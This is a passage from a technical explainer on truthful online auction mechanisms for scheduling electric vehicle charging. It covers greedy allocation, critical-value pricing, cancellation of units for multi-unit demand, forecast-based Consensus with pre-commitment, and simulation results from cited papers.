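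Suppose a truthful rule guaranteed 51%. If Fay claims she must leave after hour 1, the operator has to charge her first and Gus second, since one charge would give at most 101 out of 201, or 50.2%. It would have to do the same if she reported only 97, because 100 out of 197 is still below 51%. Her price is therefore at most 97, so she gains at least 4. By the same reasoning, Gus could claim to leave after hour 1 and get a charge for at most 98, gaining at least 2.

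Now suppose that Hana may arrive for hour 2 only, with a value of a million. If she comes, the rule must give her that hour. An honest Fay who didn't get hour 1 would then get nothing, and would have done better by claiming to leave early. A truthful rule must therefore give hour 1 to an honest Fay and, for the same reason, to an honest Gus, but it can't give it to both. Bringing the two values closer together rules out any guarantee above one half.

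An operator can guarantee more if the mechanism doesn't have to be truthful. *A φ-Competitive Algorithm for Scheduling Packets with Deadlines* (Veselý, Chrobak and colleagues, 2018) studies the same problem for data packets in a network switch. Its algorithm has a ratio of about 1.618, the golden ratio, which guarantees 61.8% of the hindsight total. Earlier work had shown that no deterministic algorithm can do better. According to the paper, the best previous ratio for the general problem was 1.828, although Parkes wrote in 2007 that an algorithm with a ratio of 1.618 already existed. Earlier algorithms had reached 1.618 only in special cases, such as when packets expire in the order they arrive.

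Each hour, the algorithm works out the most valuable set of waiting packets it could still send if no more arrived. It then weighs the value of sending each packet in this plan against the value of the packet that would replace it. To beat the greedy rule, an algorithm must sometimes serve an urgent user before a more valuable patient one. Patient users then have a reason to claim to be urgent.

### When drivers learn the price

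Under the greedy rule, Alice charges in hour 1 but can't know her price until the end of hour 2. If Carol hadn't come, the price would have been 0 instead of 60. In *Prompt Mechanisms for Online Auctions*, Cole, Dobzinski and Fleischer call such a mechanism "tardy", and call a mechanism "prompt" if it sets the price as soon as the user wins. They object that with a tardy mechanism, winners don't know how much money they have left, the seller may struggle to collect late payments, and buyers have to trust the seller to calculate the price correctly.

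Their own prompt rule keeps a provisional winner for every future hour. A new driver competes only for the hour in her stay whose provisional winner has the lowest value, and she replaces that winner if her value is higher. Suppose the operator considers Alice before Bob and breaks ties in favor of the earlier hour. Alice takes hour 1, Bob takes hour 2, and Carol fails to displace him. Alice pays nothing and Bob pays 60, and each knows the price when the charge begins. If the operator had considered Bob first, Bob would have paid nothing and Alice would have paid 60.

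This rule also guarantees half of the hindsight total, and Cole and colleagues prove that no deterministic prompt rule can do better. But it is truthful only about values. The operator doesn't need to forecast who will come, but once a driver arrives, it must know her true arrival and departure times without relying on what she reports.

They also give a randomized version, in which the operator assigns each new driver to one random hour of her stay and holds an ordinary Vickrey auction every hour. This removes the flaw in the repeated Vickrey auction, because drivers can no longer choose which auction to win. But the rule is only proven to achieve at least a tenth of the hindsight total, and in one example it fills an average of 11 of every 24 hours when the best schedule fills them all.

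### False departure times

So far, drivers could not overstate their stay. Suppose they can, and that Alice has to leave after hour 1. Her price is 80 if she reports this truthfully, but 60 if she claims she will stay until the end of hour 2. The greedy rule charges her car in hour 1 either way.

Changing the prices won't solve this. Parkes proves that if users can lie freely about departure, no deterministic truthful rule can guarantee any fixed share of the hindsight total, again assuming voluntary participation and no payments to drivers who go without. Consider 24 drivers who are all there for the same 24 hours and have values close to 100:

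1. For each driver there must be some value at which she would get hour 1 if she said she had to leave after it. Otherwise the rule would fail badly if she really had to leave and valued the charge at a billion.
2. A patient driver whose value is above this price must also get hour 1. If the operator made her wait, urgent drivers with ever higher values could take all the later hours. She would then go without, and would have done better by claiming to be urgent.
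3. The price for a patient driver can't be lower than for an urgent one. If it were, an urgent driver would claim to be patient and get the same hour for less.
4. Every patient driver who gets a charge must therefore have a value at or above the price for urgent drivers. Apart from exact ties, which a small change in values removes, she has to get hour 1.

Only one driver can have hour 1, so the other 23 get nothing. The operator achieves about 1/24 of the possible total, and this share falls as the day gets longer.

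The operator can prevent this problem by withholding the benefit until the reported departure. Alice's charge would then reach her an hour too late to be useful, so she would not make the claim. Parkes states the general requirement in terms of a driver's critical departure, the earliest departure she could have reported without raising her price. A monotonic policy is truthful despite false departures if no driver receives the benefit before her critical departure. If Alice can stay for two hours and says so, her critical departure is hour 2, because reporting an earlier departure would raise her price from 60 to 80.

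It may be easier for a charging site not to ask about departures at all. The greedy rule depends only on which cars are present, so the operator can wait until a car unplugs and then calculate the price for the actual stay. Alice would pay 80 if she left after hour 1. Hajiaghayi and colleagues have this kind of physical check in mind when they rule out late departures. However, a longer stay never costs more and may cost less, so drivers have a reason to leave charged cars plugged in. This would be a problem at a site that is short of parking bays.

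Under the greedy rule, a driver gains nothing by claiming to arrive earlier than she does, even at a site that takes bookings through an app. She may win an hour she can't use and have to pay for it. If she wins none of the extra hours, the winning values in them were all higher than hers, so including them doesn't lower her price.

Random choices can help a little when departure times are private. Cole and colleagues guess each driver's departure by random sampling and guarantee a share of order 1/log m over m hours. They also prove that no truthful random rule can guarantee more than half in this case. They leave open whether such a rule can guarantee a share that doesn't shrink as m grows.

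### What a forecast would add

The A-B-C site shows what the operator gives up. C comes with probability 1/2, and the optimal policy uses the VCG payments described earlier.

| | Greedy rule | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total if C comes | 16 | 14 |
| Total if C stays away | 6 | 10 |
| Average total | 11 | 12 |
| Average revenue | 2 | 6 |
| A's average utility | 4 | 3 |
| B's average utility | 0 | 1 |

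The greedy rule charges A first. A's driver pays 4 if C comes and nothing otherwise, and reporting truthfully is best for her either way. Neither she nor the operator needs to know the probability that C comes. The operator only has to compare the waiting cars each hour and rerun the rule without a driver to set that driver's price, so it doesn't need to solve an MDP.

In return, the operator loses 1 in average value and 4 in average revenue. Low revenue is a general weakness of such rules. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that the greedy rule can collect an arbitrarily small fraction of what VCG payments would raise with hindsight. No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a fixed fraction of that revenue if it always favors the higher-value driver among those who can use only the current hour.

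The rule also requires that each driver's preferences can be described by one number and one stay. The proof for critical values therefore doesn't cover a driver whose value falls with every hour of waiting, or one who values a second unit at half as much as the first, although VCG payments work for both.

The worst-case ratio of 2 means that the greedy total is at least half of the hindsight total on every possible day. It doesn't measure how much the rule loses on average, or whether a forecast would improve on it. At this site, the optimal policy also charges A first whenever C's probability is above 2/3, so the greedy rule then loses nothing by ignoring the forecast. If C never comes, the greedy rule gets 6 out of a possible 10 every day, and a guarantee of one half is of little use to an operator that knows this.

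### Random choices and unreliable forecasts

Random choices can improve on the factor of 2. *Truthful Matching with Online Items and Offline Agents* (Feldman, Fusco and colleagues, 2022) studies users with private values but publicly known times at which they want an item. Its mechanism multiplies each user's value by a random factor and then applies the greedy rule. It achieves a ratio of e/(e − 1), about 1.58, so it guarantees 63% of the hindsight total on average over the random factors. In the earlier example with values of 101 and 100, the factors would put the urgent driver first almost half the time, raising the average total from 101 to about 150.

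Honesty is optimal in this mechanism whatever the factors turn out to be. For any given factors, the mechanism is the greedy rule with rescaled values, so the argument about shorter stays should also apply, as long as a driver's factor doesn't depend on her report. Requiring truthfulness doesn't seem to worsen the ratio, since in 2018 Veselý and colleagues gave the same ratio as the best known for randomized algorithms that ignore incentives. They put the theoretical limit at 1.25 or higher, so better algorithms may exist.

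Feldman and colleagues' result requires the operator to set payments at the end. If the operator must set them immediately, and learns only hour by hour who wants to charge, it can never let the price fall, because drivers would wait for the drop. A deterministic rule then can't guarantee more than 1/ν of the hindsight total, where ν is the smaller of the number of users and the number of hours.

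An operator may also have a forecast that it only partly trusts. Researchers judge rules for using such a forecast by their consistency, the guarantee when the forecast is right, and their robustness, the guarantee when it is wrong. *Learning-Augmented Online Packet Scheduling with Deadlines* (Liang, Stein and Wei, 2023) presents an algorithm that starts with the best schedule for the predicted arrivals. At each step, the algorithm compares the value it has achieved so far with the value the best schedule for the actual arrivals would have achieved by then. If the ratio of the second value to the first exceeds a chosen limit ρ, the algorithm switches to a rule that uses no forecast until the ratio falls back within the limit.

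With a perfect forecast, the result is optimal. With ρ = 1.5 and the 1.618 algorithm as the fallback, the ratio is never worse than 1.5 + 1.618 + 1 ≈ 4.1, however wrong the forecast. Liang and colleagues also prove that no deterministic algorithm that is optimal under a perfect forecast can guarantee a ratio better than 2 when the forecast is wrong. In their experiments, the algorithm beat several forecast-free rules, including the greedy one, when forecast errors were small. Liang and colleagues assume that users are honest, but the switching may undermine honesty because a driver's report can affect when the algorithm switches.

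Balkanski, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2023), in *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions*, do allow users to lie about value, arrival and departure, but they sell only a single item, like one full battery. The seller has a prediction of the highest value among n bidders and chooses a number α between 0 and 1 to express its trust in it. With α = 1/2, the auction has three phases:

1. The seller watches until a quarter of the bidders have left.
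2. Until another half have left, it offers the item to anyone whose value is at least the predicted maximum.
3. After that, it offers the item at the highest value seen in the first two phases.

The auction is truthful. In expectation, it achieves at least a share α of the highest value if the prediction is right and at least (1 − α²)/4 if it is wrong. Here, those shares are 50% and about 19%. Both guarantees assume that values are matched with arrival and departure times at random, so they are weaker than a guarantee for every possible day.

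*Single-Sample and Robust Online Resource Allocation* (2025) shows that a single sample from the distribution of each request can sometimes be enough to set truthful posted prices that come within a small fraction ε of the maximum total value. The method also tolerates some corrupted requests.

Another approach uses a forecast to choose the allocation but doesn't rely on it to keep users honest. In *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to accept or reject each request on arrival. The network's structure ensures that reporting a higher value never turns acceptance into rejection, and that making a request longer or larger never turns rejection into acceptance. Each accepted user pays the lowest value that the network would have accepted, which the operator finds by testing different values. Poor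 training can therefore reduce total value, but it can't make lying profitable.

In simulations with four types of resource, the trained network achieved 97.8% of an upper bound on the hindsight total, compared with 93.8% for an earlier linear version and 89.0% for serving requests in order of arrival. In another test, it achieved 91.2%, while a different monotonic network reached 94.6%. The mechanism assumes that the operator observes arrival times and that a rejected user can't wait and try again. It also has no worst-case ratio, so if real arrivals differ from the simulated ones, honesty is still optimal for users, but the total value could be far below the hindsight optimum.

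## What changes when each electric vehicle wants several units of charge?

The greedy rule is truthful when each driver wants one unit of energy, but most cars can use several. The natural extension gives each unit to the driver who values one more unit the most. *An Online Mechanism for Multi-Unit Demand* (Robu, Gerding and colleagues, 2013) shows that no payments can make this rule truthful. The paper's solution is for the operator to cancel some of the energy the rule would allocate. Honest reporting is then a dominant strategy, and the operator still needs no forecast.

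The mechanism grew out of two papers from 2011. Gerding, Robu and colleagues, in *Online Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging*, assumed that all cars charge at the same speed. Robu, Stein and colleagues, in *An Online Mechanism for Multi-Speed Electric Vehicle Charging*, allowed different speeds.

### Why a hybrid's second unit is worth less

A plug-in hybrid has a battery and a petrol engine, so its driver can make any trip without a full battery. A unit of electricity is worth the petrol it saves, and it saves petrol only if the driver travels far enough to use it. According to Robu and colleagues, one more kilowatt-hour in a battery that already holds c is worth

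(p/g) · e · Prob(m > c · e)

Here p is the price of a liter of petrol, g and e are the miles the car travels per liter and per kilowatt-hour, and m is the length of the next trip in miles. The probability cannot rise as c rises, so no unit is worth more than the one before it.

Suppose petrol costs £1.30 a liter, and a car travels 13.5 miles on a liter and 3 miles on a kilowatt-hour. Every 3 kWh it uses saves 87p of petrol. The simulations treat 3 kWh as one unit, which is about what a British household socket delivers in an hour. A driver who always travels at least 9 miles values the first unit at 87p. If half of her trips end there and the other half cover at least 18 miles, she values the second at 43p. For one car in the trial data, the first unit was worth 67p and the seventh less than 4p. Values don't fall this way for a fully electric car that needs a fixed amount of charge for its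 next trip.

A driver's type is now (v, a, d, r). Here v lists her value for each successive unit of charge, a and d are her arrival and departure times, and r is the most units her car can take in an hour. She reports her arrival by plugging in and her departure by unplugging, so she can misreport them only by plugging in late or unplugging early. She states v and r when she plugs in and can't change either while the car is there. She can understate r, but overstating it could destroy the battery. Few drivers could list v themselves, and Robu and colleagues suggest that software could work it out from past journeys.

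### Why no payment makes the greedy rule truthful

Suppose a site has one unit available in each of two hours, and three cars want it:

| Car | Present in | Value of first unit | Value of second unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hours 1 and 2 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | Hour 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Hour 2 | 2 | 0 |

The greedy rule gives both units to car 1, whose 10 beats car 2's 5 and whose 4 then beats car 3's 2. In a truthful mechanism, the price of one or two units can depend on the other cars' reports but not on the values that car 1's driver reports. The same prices must therefore keep her honest whatever her values are, and this determines them:

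- **One unit must cost 2.** Suppose the driver wanted only one unit. With a value just above 2, she would lose hour 1 and win hour 2, so at any higher price she could lose money by being honest. With a value just below 2 she would get nothing, so at any lower price she would exaggerate.
- **Two units must cost at least 7.** Suppose she valued both units at just under 5. She would lose hour 1, win hour 2 and pay 2. If a second unit added less than 5 to her bill, she would claim values of 10 and 4 to get both.

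Her true values are 10 and 4, so one unit gives her a utility of 10 − 2 = 8, and two units give her at most 14 − 7 = 7. She therefore prefers one unit, and can get it by claiming that a second is worthless to her.

The greedy rule fails because it uses her most valuable unit to win hour 1, the most contested hour. Her second unit then only has to beat car 3, so the rule underestimates what other cars lose when she gets it. If she took just one unit, she could take it in hour 2 and leave hour 1 to car 2. Giving her a second unit therefore deprives car 2 of a charge worth 5, while she values that unit at only 4.

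The greedy rule violates a condition called weak monotonicity. Let V(k, θ) be the value of k units to a driver of type θ. If type θ gets k units and type θ′ gets k′, the condition requires

V(k′, θ′) − V(k, θ′) ≥ V(k′, θ) − V(k, θ)

If reporting type θ′ instead of θ brings extra units, those units must be worth at least as much to a driver of type θ′ as to a driver of type θ. In the example, a driver who values the first unit at 10 and the second at 4 gets two units, while a driver who values each at 4.5 gets only one. The condition fails because the second unit is worth less to the driver who gets it than to the one who doesn't. Robu and colleagues rely on a result by Bikhchandani and colleagues that every dominant-strategy mechanism must satisfy this condition.

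### A price for every unit

In the repaired mechanism, the operator first allocates units provisionally by the greedy rule. It then compares each unit's value with a price, which it calculates in three steps:

1. Rerun the market without the driver, starting from the hour when she plugged in.
2. For each hour since then, note the lowest winning values, as many as the number of units her car can take in an hour. An unused unit counts as zero.
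3. Put all these numbers in one list and sort it from lowest to highest. The first number is the price of her first unit, the second is the price of her second unit, and so on.

For example, suppose a site has four units in an hour and the other cars' values for a unit are 10, 9, 7, 5, 4 and 1. Without another car, the four highest values win. If a car that can take two units joins for just this hour, it would pay 5 for one unit, because it displaces the 5, or 12 for two, because it displaces the 5 and the 7.

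In the example with three cars, if car 1 were absent, car 2 would win hour 1 with a bid of 5 and car 3 would win hour 2 with a bid of 2. Car 1's first unit is therefore priced at 2 and its second at 5. Its driver values the first unit at 10, so she keeps it. She values the second at only 4, so the operator cancels it. She pays 2 and has a utility of 8, as much as she could have gained by lying under the greedy rule.

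A driver does best to report her values truthfully because the price list doesn't depend on them. Prices rise from one unit to the next while values fall, so if one unit costs more than it is worth, every later unit does too. The operator stops at the first such unit, as the driver would if she were buying for herself. This stopping rule would fail for a car that needs two units or none. Suppose the first unit is worth 0 and the second adds 10, and their prices are 2 and 5. The driver would pay 7 for both, but the operator would cancel both because the first is worthless alone.

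Drivers don't gain by lying about time or charging speed either. Plugging in late, unplugging early or claiming a slower charging rate can only remove numbers from the list. Removing numbers can't make the lowest one left any lower, or the second lowest, and so on, so the driver never pays less for the same number of units.

### Cancelling at once or on departure

The operator can cancel a unit before delivering it, or charge the car provisionally and take back any excess when the driver leaves. Robu and colleagues compare the two versions by adding a third hour to the example, again with one unit. Cars 1 and 3 now stay until the end of hour 3.

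| | Immediate cancellation | Cancellation on departure |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Car 1 | Car 1 |
| Hour 2 | Nobody | Car 1 |
| Hour 3 | Car 1 | Car 3 |
| Car 1 pays | 2 for two units | 2 for two units |
| Car 3 pays | – | 0 for one unit |
| Total value | 14 | 16 |

In hour 2, the price list for car 1 is still 2, 5, so car 1 doesn't get a second unit under immediate cancellation. But without car 1, car 3 would have charged in hour 2 and nobody would have wanted hour 3. Hour 3 therefore adds a zero to the list, making it 0, 2, 5. The second unit now costs 2, so car 1 can have it, but the operator has already wasted hour 2.

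The operator can't give the wasted unit to car 3, because car 3 would have to beat car 1's value of 4 in either hour. When the operator cancels on departure instead, car 1 already has both of its units by hour 3, so car 3 gets that hour. Both units are worth their price by the time car 1 departs, so the operator cancels neither. An operator with perfect foresight would do better than either version by charging car 2 in hour 1 and car 1 in the other two hours, for a total of 19.

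Car 3 gets its unit for free because nobody else wants it. The operator can set a minimum price to raise more revenue, and the mechanism stays truthful as long as the minimum is the same in every hour. If it varied, drivers might time their arrival to get a lower minimum. A minimum price also leaves some energy unsold.

### How much value cancellation can waste

Cancellation on departure never takes back more than half of the units that a car has received. Suppose the car has received n units and may keep k of them. Let vⱼ be the value of its jth unit and pⱼ the price. The first unit to go is worth less than its price, so

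vₖ₊₁ < pₖ₊₁

But the greedy rule gives a unit to a car only if the car's value is high enough to beat a rival's. The car's least valuable unit must be worth at least the lowest price on the list, the next at least the second-lowest price, and so on. Counting up from the bottom gives

vₖ₊₁ ≥ pₙ₋ₖ

Together, these mean that pₙ₋ₖ is below pₖ₊₁. Prices never fall along the list, so the number of cancelled units, n − k, is at most k.

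A car can lose half the units it wins. Suppose it stays for eight hours and values its first four units at 4 each and the next four at 2 each. A different rival appears every hour, and values a unit at 3 in the first four hours and at 1 in the last four. The car wins every hour, but the prices for its eight units are 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 3. The operator takes back four units because they are priced at 3 each and the car values them at only 2. The total value is 16. With hindsight, the operator could have served the first four rivals and then the car, for a total of 28.

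Robu and colleagues also prove that the total is always at least half of the hindsight total, the same guarantee that the greedy rule gives when each driver wants one unit. As in the one-unit proof, they match units in the hindsight schedule with units that drivers keep. The new step is to show that each kept unit can cause at most one other unit in the hindsight schedule to be displaced or cancelled.

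Immediate cancellation has no such guarantee. Suppose a car values its first, second and third units at 30, 29 and 28. Its rivals value a unit at 29.5 in hour 1, 28.5 in hours 2 and 3, and 27.5 in hours 4 to 6, so the car outbids them every hour. It keeps its unit in hour 1. In hour 2, a second unit would cost 29.5, which is more than the car's value of 29, so the operator cancels it. The car gets its second unit in hour 3, when the price falls to 28.5, and its third in hour 6. The operator wastes three of the six units.

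If the same pattern continues for n units, it lasts n(n + 1)/2 hours, and the operator cancels a share (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the units. This share is 80% for nine units over 45 hours and approaches 100% as n grows. If the values are all close together, the operator's share of the hindsight total falls towards zero. The example requires a car with almost unlimited patience and demand that outbids everyone, conditions that Robu and colleagues say would not occur in practice.

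Immediate cancellation is also much harder to compute than cancellation on departure. If the operator cancels on departure, cancellations don't affect what other cars receive, so the operator can find a car's prices by rerunning the ordinary greedy rule without that car. The work per hour then grows roughly with the square of the number of cars.

With immediate cancellation, a car that loses a unit keeps competing for another, which changes the allocation in later hours. To find car 1's prices, the operator has to work out which units it would have cancelled if car 1 were absent. That depends on car 2's prices in the smaller market, which in turn depend on a market without either car. In the worst case, the operator has to consider every subset of the N cars, and the work grows in proportion to N · 2ᴺ. For 30 cars, this is about 32 billion steps.

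Robu and colleagues reduce the computation by first finding an upper and a lower limit for each price. If the value of a unit lies outside these limits, the operator can decide without knowing the exact price. This typically cuts the running time by at least 99%, but the worst-case running time is still exponential. They could simulate immediate cancellation only when supply was low. With cancellation on departure, a full day with 200 cars took less than a tenth of a second.

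### What the simulations found

The first simulations used made-up users, with one unit available each hour. The table gives each rule's approximate share of the hindsight total.

| Rule | Truthful | Share of hindsight total |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no cancellation | No | 99% |
| Weighted mix of value and urgency | No | 99% |
| Cancellation on departure | Yes | 96% |
| Immediate cancellation | Yes | 95% |
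| Best fixed price | Yes | 81–83% |

The results for the two untruthful rules assume that drivers report honestly, so they show the value lost to cancellation, not how those rules would perform if drivers lied. The fixed price also had an advantage, because Robu and colleagues tried every price in one-penny steps and kept the best one for each setting, which an operator without a forecast couldn't do. Even so, the fixed price did worse because it can't respond to hourly changes in demand. The operator cancelled at most about 7% of units, far below the worst cases.

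For a more realistic test, Robu and colleagues used records from CABLED, a trial that lent 110 electric cars to the public in Coventry and Birmingham. They used 4,302 journeys that 56 of the cars made between charges. These cars were fully electric, so the test relies on the assumption that hybrid drivers would travel and plug in similarly.

Each simulated day covered 30 households with up to 60 hybrids. The cars could use the capacity the local transformer had left after the households' ordinary consumption. This spare capacity was 99 kWh (33 units) a day with low supply and 615 kWh (205 units) with high supply. Each result was an average over 1,000 random samples of cars.

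With low supply, both versions achieved around 90% of the hindsight total, less than with the made-up users. This is partly because most of the spare capacity came at night and some cars left much sooner than others. In such cases it is often better to make a patient car wait even if its value is higher, which the greedy rule never does. Both versions still beat the best fixed price, though by a smaller margin.

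In the best-known result, about 40 cars in the neighborhood could each save at least 40p of petrol a day if the operator gave out energy at random and for free. With either version of the mechanism, about 60 could, or 50% more. The 2011 papers report similar differences in other settings. Gerding and colleagues found that in a neighborhood of 30 houses, 14 cars instead of 10 could each save £1 a day, and the paper on charging speeds reports that 50 instead of 35 could save 70p.

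These savings don't subtract what drivers pay for the electricity. In a related simulation with 60 cars and low supply, each driver kept only about 8p to 14p a day after paying. Under random allocation, drivers pay nothing and keep everything they save. It saved 40 cars about £16 a day in total, and even if this total didn't rise with 60 cars, each driver would keep about 27p. The mechanism saves more petrol, but drivers would probably prefer random allocation unless the operator returned most of their payments in a way that didn't depend on their reports.

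### Faster chargers

A faster charger can reduce total value in this mechanism. Suppose two units are available in hour 1 and one in hour 2. A car present for both hours values its first unit at 10, its second at 8 and its third at 3. One rival, present only in hour 1, values a unit at 7, and another, present only in hour 2, values a unit at 1.

If the first car can take one unit an hour, it charges in both hours and the first rival gets the other unit in hour 1, for a total of 10 + 7 + 8 = 25. If it can take two units an hour, it uses all the capacity in hour 1 and wins hour 2 as well. Its price list is then 0, 1, 7, so the operator cancels the third unit, and the total falls to 18. The driver gets two units for 1 either way, so she gains nothing by pretending to have a slower charger.

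The simulations mostly showed the opposite effect. When Robu and colleagues replaced 60 slow chargers with ones up to four times as fast, cancellations fell by 70–80%. A car that can take several units an hour has more prices on its list, so a unit is less likely to cost more than it is worth. The neighborhood saved almost two more liters of petrol a day with low supply, and up to seven more with high supply. A driver who switched to a fast charger gained 2–3p a day with low supply and 20–25p with high supply, not counting the cost of the charger.

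### Taking energy back out of a battery

Cancellation on departure has better guarantees, but the operator has to be able to discharge a car before it leaves. In the two-hour example, car 1 ends with two units in its battery and has to give one back. Gerding and colleagues thought the energy loss would probably be negligible, since most of the discharged energy returns to the grid, but noted that discharging a battery quickly may not be practical. Robu and colleagues, in the 2011 paper on charging speeds, doubted that discharging cars before departure was realistic.

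By 2013 they had a partial answer, which is that the operator doesn't need to force anyone to give back a unit. Car 1's driver can keep the second unit if she pays 5 for it, but it is worth only 4 to her, so she would rather give it back.

This works only if the driver loses nothing by returning the unit. If a battery discharges no faster than it charges, returning a unit that took an hour to load takes at least another hour, and the driver has to say in advance when she is leaving. Discharging may also wear out the battery. Any loss from delay or wear reduces her utility from reporting honestly below 8, while she can still get 8 by claiming at the start that a second unit is worthless to her.

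An operator that can't discharge cars could use the greedy rule without cancellation and accept that some drivers will lie. Robu and colleagues estimated how much a driver could gain by lying if she foresaw every price and everyone else was honest. In the neighborhood with low supply, the average gain was at most about 3%. Where lying helped, the average increase in utility was up to 30%. Opportunities to gain by lying shrank as fast chargers spread, in one setting from more than 8% to about 0.2%. With high supply, a driver with a fast charger could expect to gain less than £1 a year. These estimates don't show what would happen if many drivers lied at once.

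### Mechanisms that never take energy back

Hayakawa, Gerding and colleagues (2018), in *Price-based Online Mechanisms for Settings with Uncertain Future Procurement Costs*, rule out cancellation. The operator sets a price for every quantity a driver might receive and gives her the quantity that maximizes her reported value minus the price. The prices can't depend on her reported values, and they can't fall if she reports a shorter stay or a slower charging rate. Reporting honestly is then a dominant strategy for any pattern of values, including those of drivers whose fully electric cars need a minimum amount.

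To avoid taking energy back, the operator either fixes the prices when a driver arrives or uses provisional prices that can only fall. It never delivers more than she would want at the current prices. If prices fall later, she may want more energy but will never want less.

The operator in this model buys electricity on a wholesale market and doesn't know future costs. It can buy any amount, without a fixed limit like a transformer's, though additional units may cost more. Hayakawa and colleagues prove that no allocation rule can guarantee a fixed share of the total achievable with hindsight, even if everyone is honest.

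Suppose one driver values two units at 10 and a single unit at nothing. The first unit costs 4 now, and the second will cost up to 10 in the next hour. If the operator buys the first unit and the second then costs more than 6, it loses money whether or not it buys the second. If it doesn't buy the first unit and the second turns out to cost less than 6, it misses a profitable charge.

Hayakawa and colleagues simulated three pricing rules using travel patterns from 340 residents of Nagoya. One rule charges each driver for the value others lose because of her, estimated by simulating the market without her. In the two main tests, it achieved more than 80% of the total value possible with hindsight. When actual costs could differ from the forecast by up to 50%, it could bring in about 32% more revenue or about 14% more total value than a first-come, first-served rule. But it can run at a loss,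 and first-come, first-served did better when supply was very tight or costs were easy to predict.

Drivers provide more information in advance under more recent designs. In *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations* (2025), they bid once the day before and again after the uncertainty is resolved.

Drivers in *Scheduling the Charge of Temporally Flexible Electric Vehicles* (2025) report a departure time and a desired battery level when they plug in, and the operator looks for an efficient allocation under which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. *CONSENT* (2026), which studies charging at buildings, argues that a driver can't gain by claiming an earlier departure or a greater energy need, because tighter requirements leave the operator fewer ways to keep costs down. The argument doesn't cover drivers who claim to be more flexible than they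 are.

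## How have forecast-based and market designs fared in energy systems?

Cancellation doesn't work for a fully electric car that needs 9 kWh for its next trip and can't make the trip with 6 kWh. In 2012 Stein and colleagues designed a mechanism for such cars in which honesty is a dominant strategy even though the operator uses a forecast. The forecast affects which cars the operator serves, but drivers have no reason to lie even if the forecast is wrong.

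### Promising a charge but not an hour

A driver reports how much energy she needs, what the full amount is worth to her, how fast her car can charge and how long she will stay. She can't claim to arrive earlier, stay longer or charge faster than she really can. The operator chooses whom to serve by a vote among imagined futures, a method called Consensus:

1. It draws a number of possible futures (20 in the experiments) from what it knows about arrivals.
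2. It takes the waiting car with the highest value per unit of energy. For each future, it checks whether this car would get a full charge in competition with the imagined arrivals.
3. If the answer is yes in at least half of the futures, it accepts the car. Otherwise it tries the next one.
4. After each acceptance, it tests the remaining cars again, this time reserving enough energy for the accepted car.
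5. When no other car passes, it works out a schedule for the accepted ones.

In the ordinary version of Consensus, the operator replans from scratch whenever a car arrives, and may drop a car it accepted earlier. This gives patient drivers a reason to lie about when they will leave. Suppose a site can deliver one unit an hour and every car needs one unit. Ines is there only for hour 1 and values a unit at 1, while Jack is there for both hours and values it at 100. The operator expects nobody else, so it accepts both and charges Ines's car first. Then Kira arrives for hour 2 with a value of 200, and the operator drops Jack to serve her. If Jack had claimed to be leaving after hour 1, he would have got Ines's slot at a price of 1.

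Earlier designs dealt with this by "ironing", or cancelling any charge that a driver might have obtained by lying. If Jack reported that he had to leave after hour 1, the operator would leave his car uncharged and waste the hour, even if he was telling the truth. Checking every possible lie also takes a lot of computation.

Stein and colleagues instead use pre-commitment. Once a car wins a vote, the operator promises to deliver its full charge before its reported departure, but doesn't say when. The operator can still interrupt the car to serve a more urgent one, as long as it keeps every promise. Jack's patience now helps him, because a car that stays longer can be scheduled in more of the imagined futures.

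Forecast errors do more harm because the operator must keep its promises. If it expects nobody else, it promises charges to both Ines and Jack and has to turn Kira away, for a total of 101 instead of the 300 possible with perfect foresight. But if more than half of the futures contain a driver like Kira, the operator refuses Ines, charges Jack in hour 1 and keeps hour 2 free for Kira, which achieves the full 300. If Kira doesn't appear, the operator loses only Ines's 1.

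Drivers could still gain by choosing when to plug in. The votes can change as the time of each imagined arrival passes, so a driver might wait until they favor her. The operator therefore repeats the vote at each of those times, so that a driver who was already plugged in wins then too. It fixes the schedule between votes so that nothing else can change the result.

An accepted driver pays her critical value, the lowest value that would have won her a promise at some point during her stay. If she has to leave early, the operator can recalculate the price for her actual stay and the energy she received, so it doesn't need to fine her.

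### How much the forecast was worth

Stein and colleagues tested the mechanism in a simulated neighborhood of 50 households with up to 100 cars. The journey data again came from the CABLED trial, and the household consumption data came from a Californian utility. Cars could charge only when the households used less than 80% of their peak, which ruled out the early evening. Some drivers would pay only 5p to 15p per kWh. Others had to travel and would pay £1.50 to £2.50 a mile, roughly the price of a taxi.

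| Rule | Forecast | Truthful | Share of hindsight total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing among cars present | No | No reports needed | About 50% with 25 cars, 5–10% with many |
| Greedy, no promises | No | No | About 93% |
| Consensus, no promises | Yes | No | About 93% |
| Greedy with promises | No | Yes | Below 35% in one setting |
| Consensus with promises | Yes | Yes | 92–97% |

Without promises, the forecast made no significant difference, because the operator could change the allocation when a driver with a higher value arrived. It made a large difference once promises were binding. The greedy rule did worst when a quarter of the drivers had high values, because the operator promised energy to low-value drivers and then had none left for the others.

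Promising to finish each charge sometimes raised the total value to drivers, even compared with the untruthful rules. Without that promise, an operator may start charging a car and later abandon it, and these drivers get no value from a partial charge.

The simulation used a good forecast, since the imagined futures came from the same records as the simulated days. The greedy rule with promises is equivalent to Consensus with a forecast that no more drivers will arrive, so its result of below 35% also shows how much a very bad forecast can lower performance. Drivers would still be honest under such a forecast, but the operator would promise its energy to the wrong ones.

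### When the price of electricity varies

An operator that buys electricity on a wholesale market faces changing costs as well as uncertain arrivals. In *Online Mechanisms for Charging Electric Vehicles* (2015), Hayakawa, Gerding and colleagues described a class of mechanisms for such operators in which truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. One mechanism achieved about 98% of the optimum in scenarios they considered realistic.

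The 2018 mechanisms of Hayakawa and colleagues, which allow for uncertain costs and never take energy back, also let drivers book before they arrive. Each driver reports a deadline, which can be before she plugs in, and the operator must settle the quantity and price by then. In the simulations, drivers booked up to 12 hours ahead.

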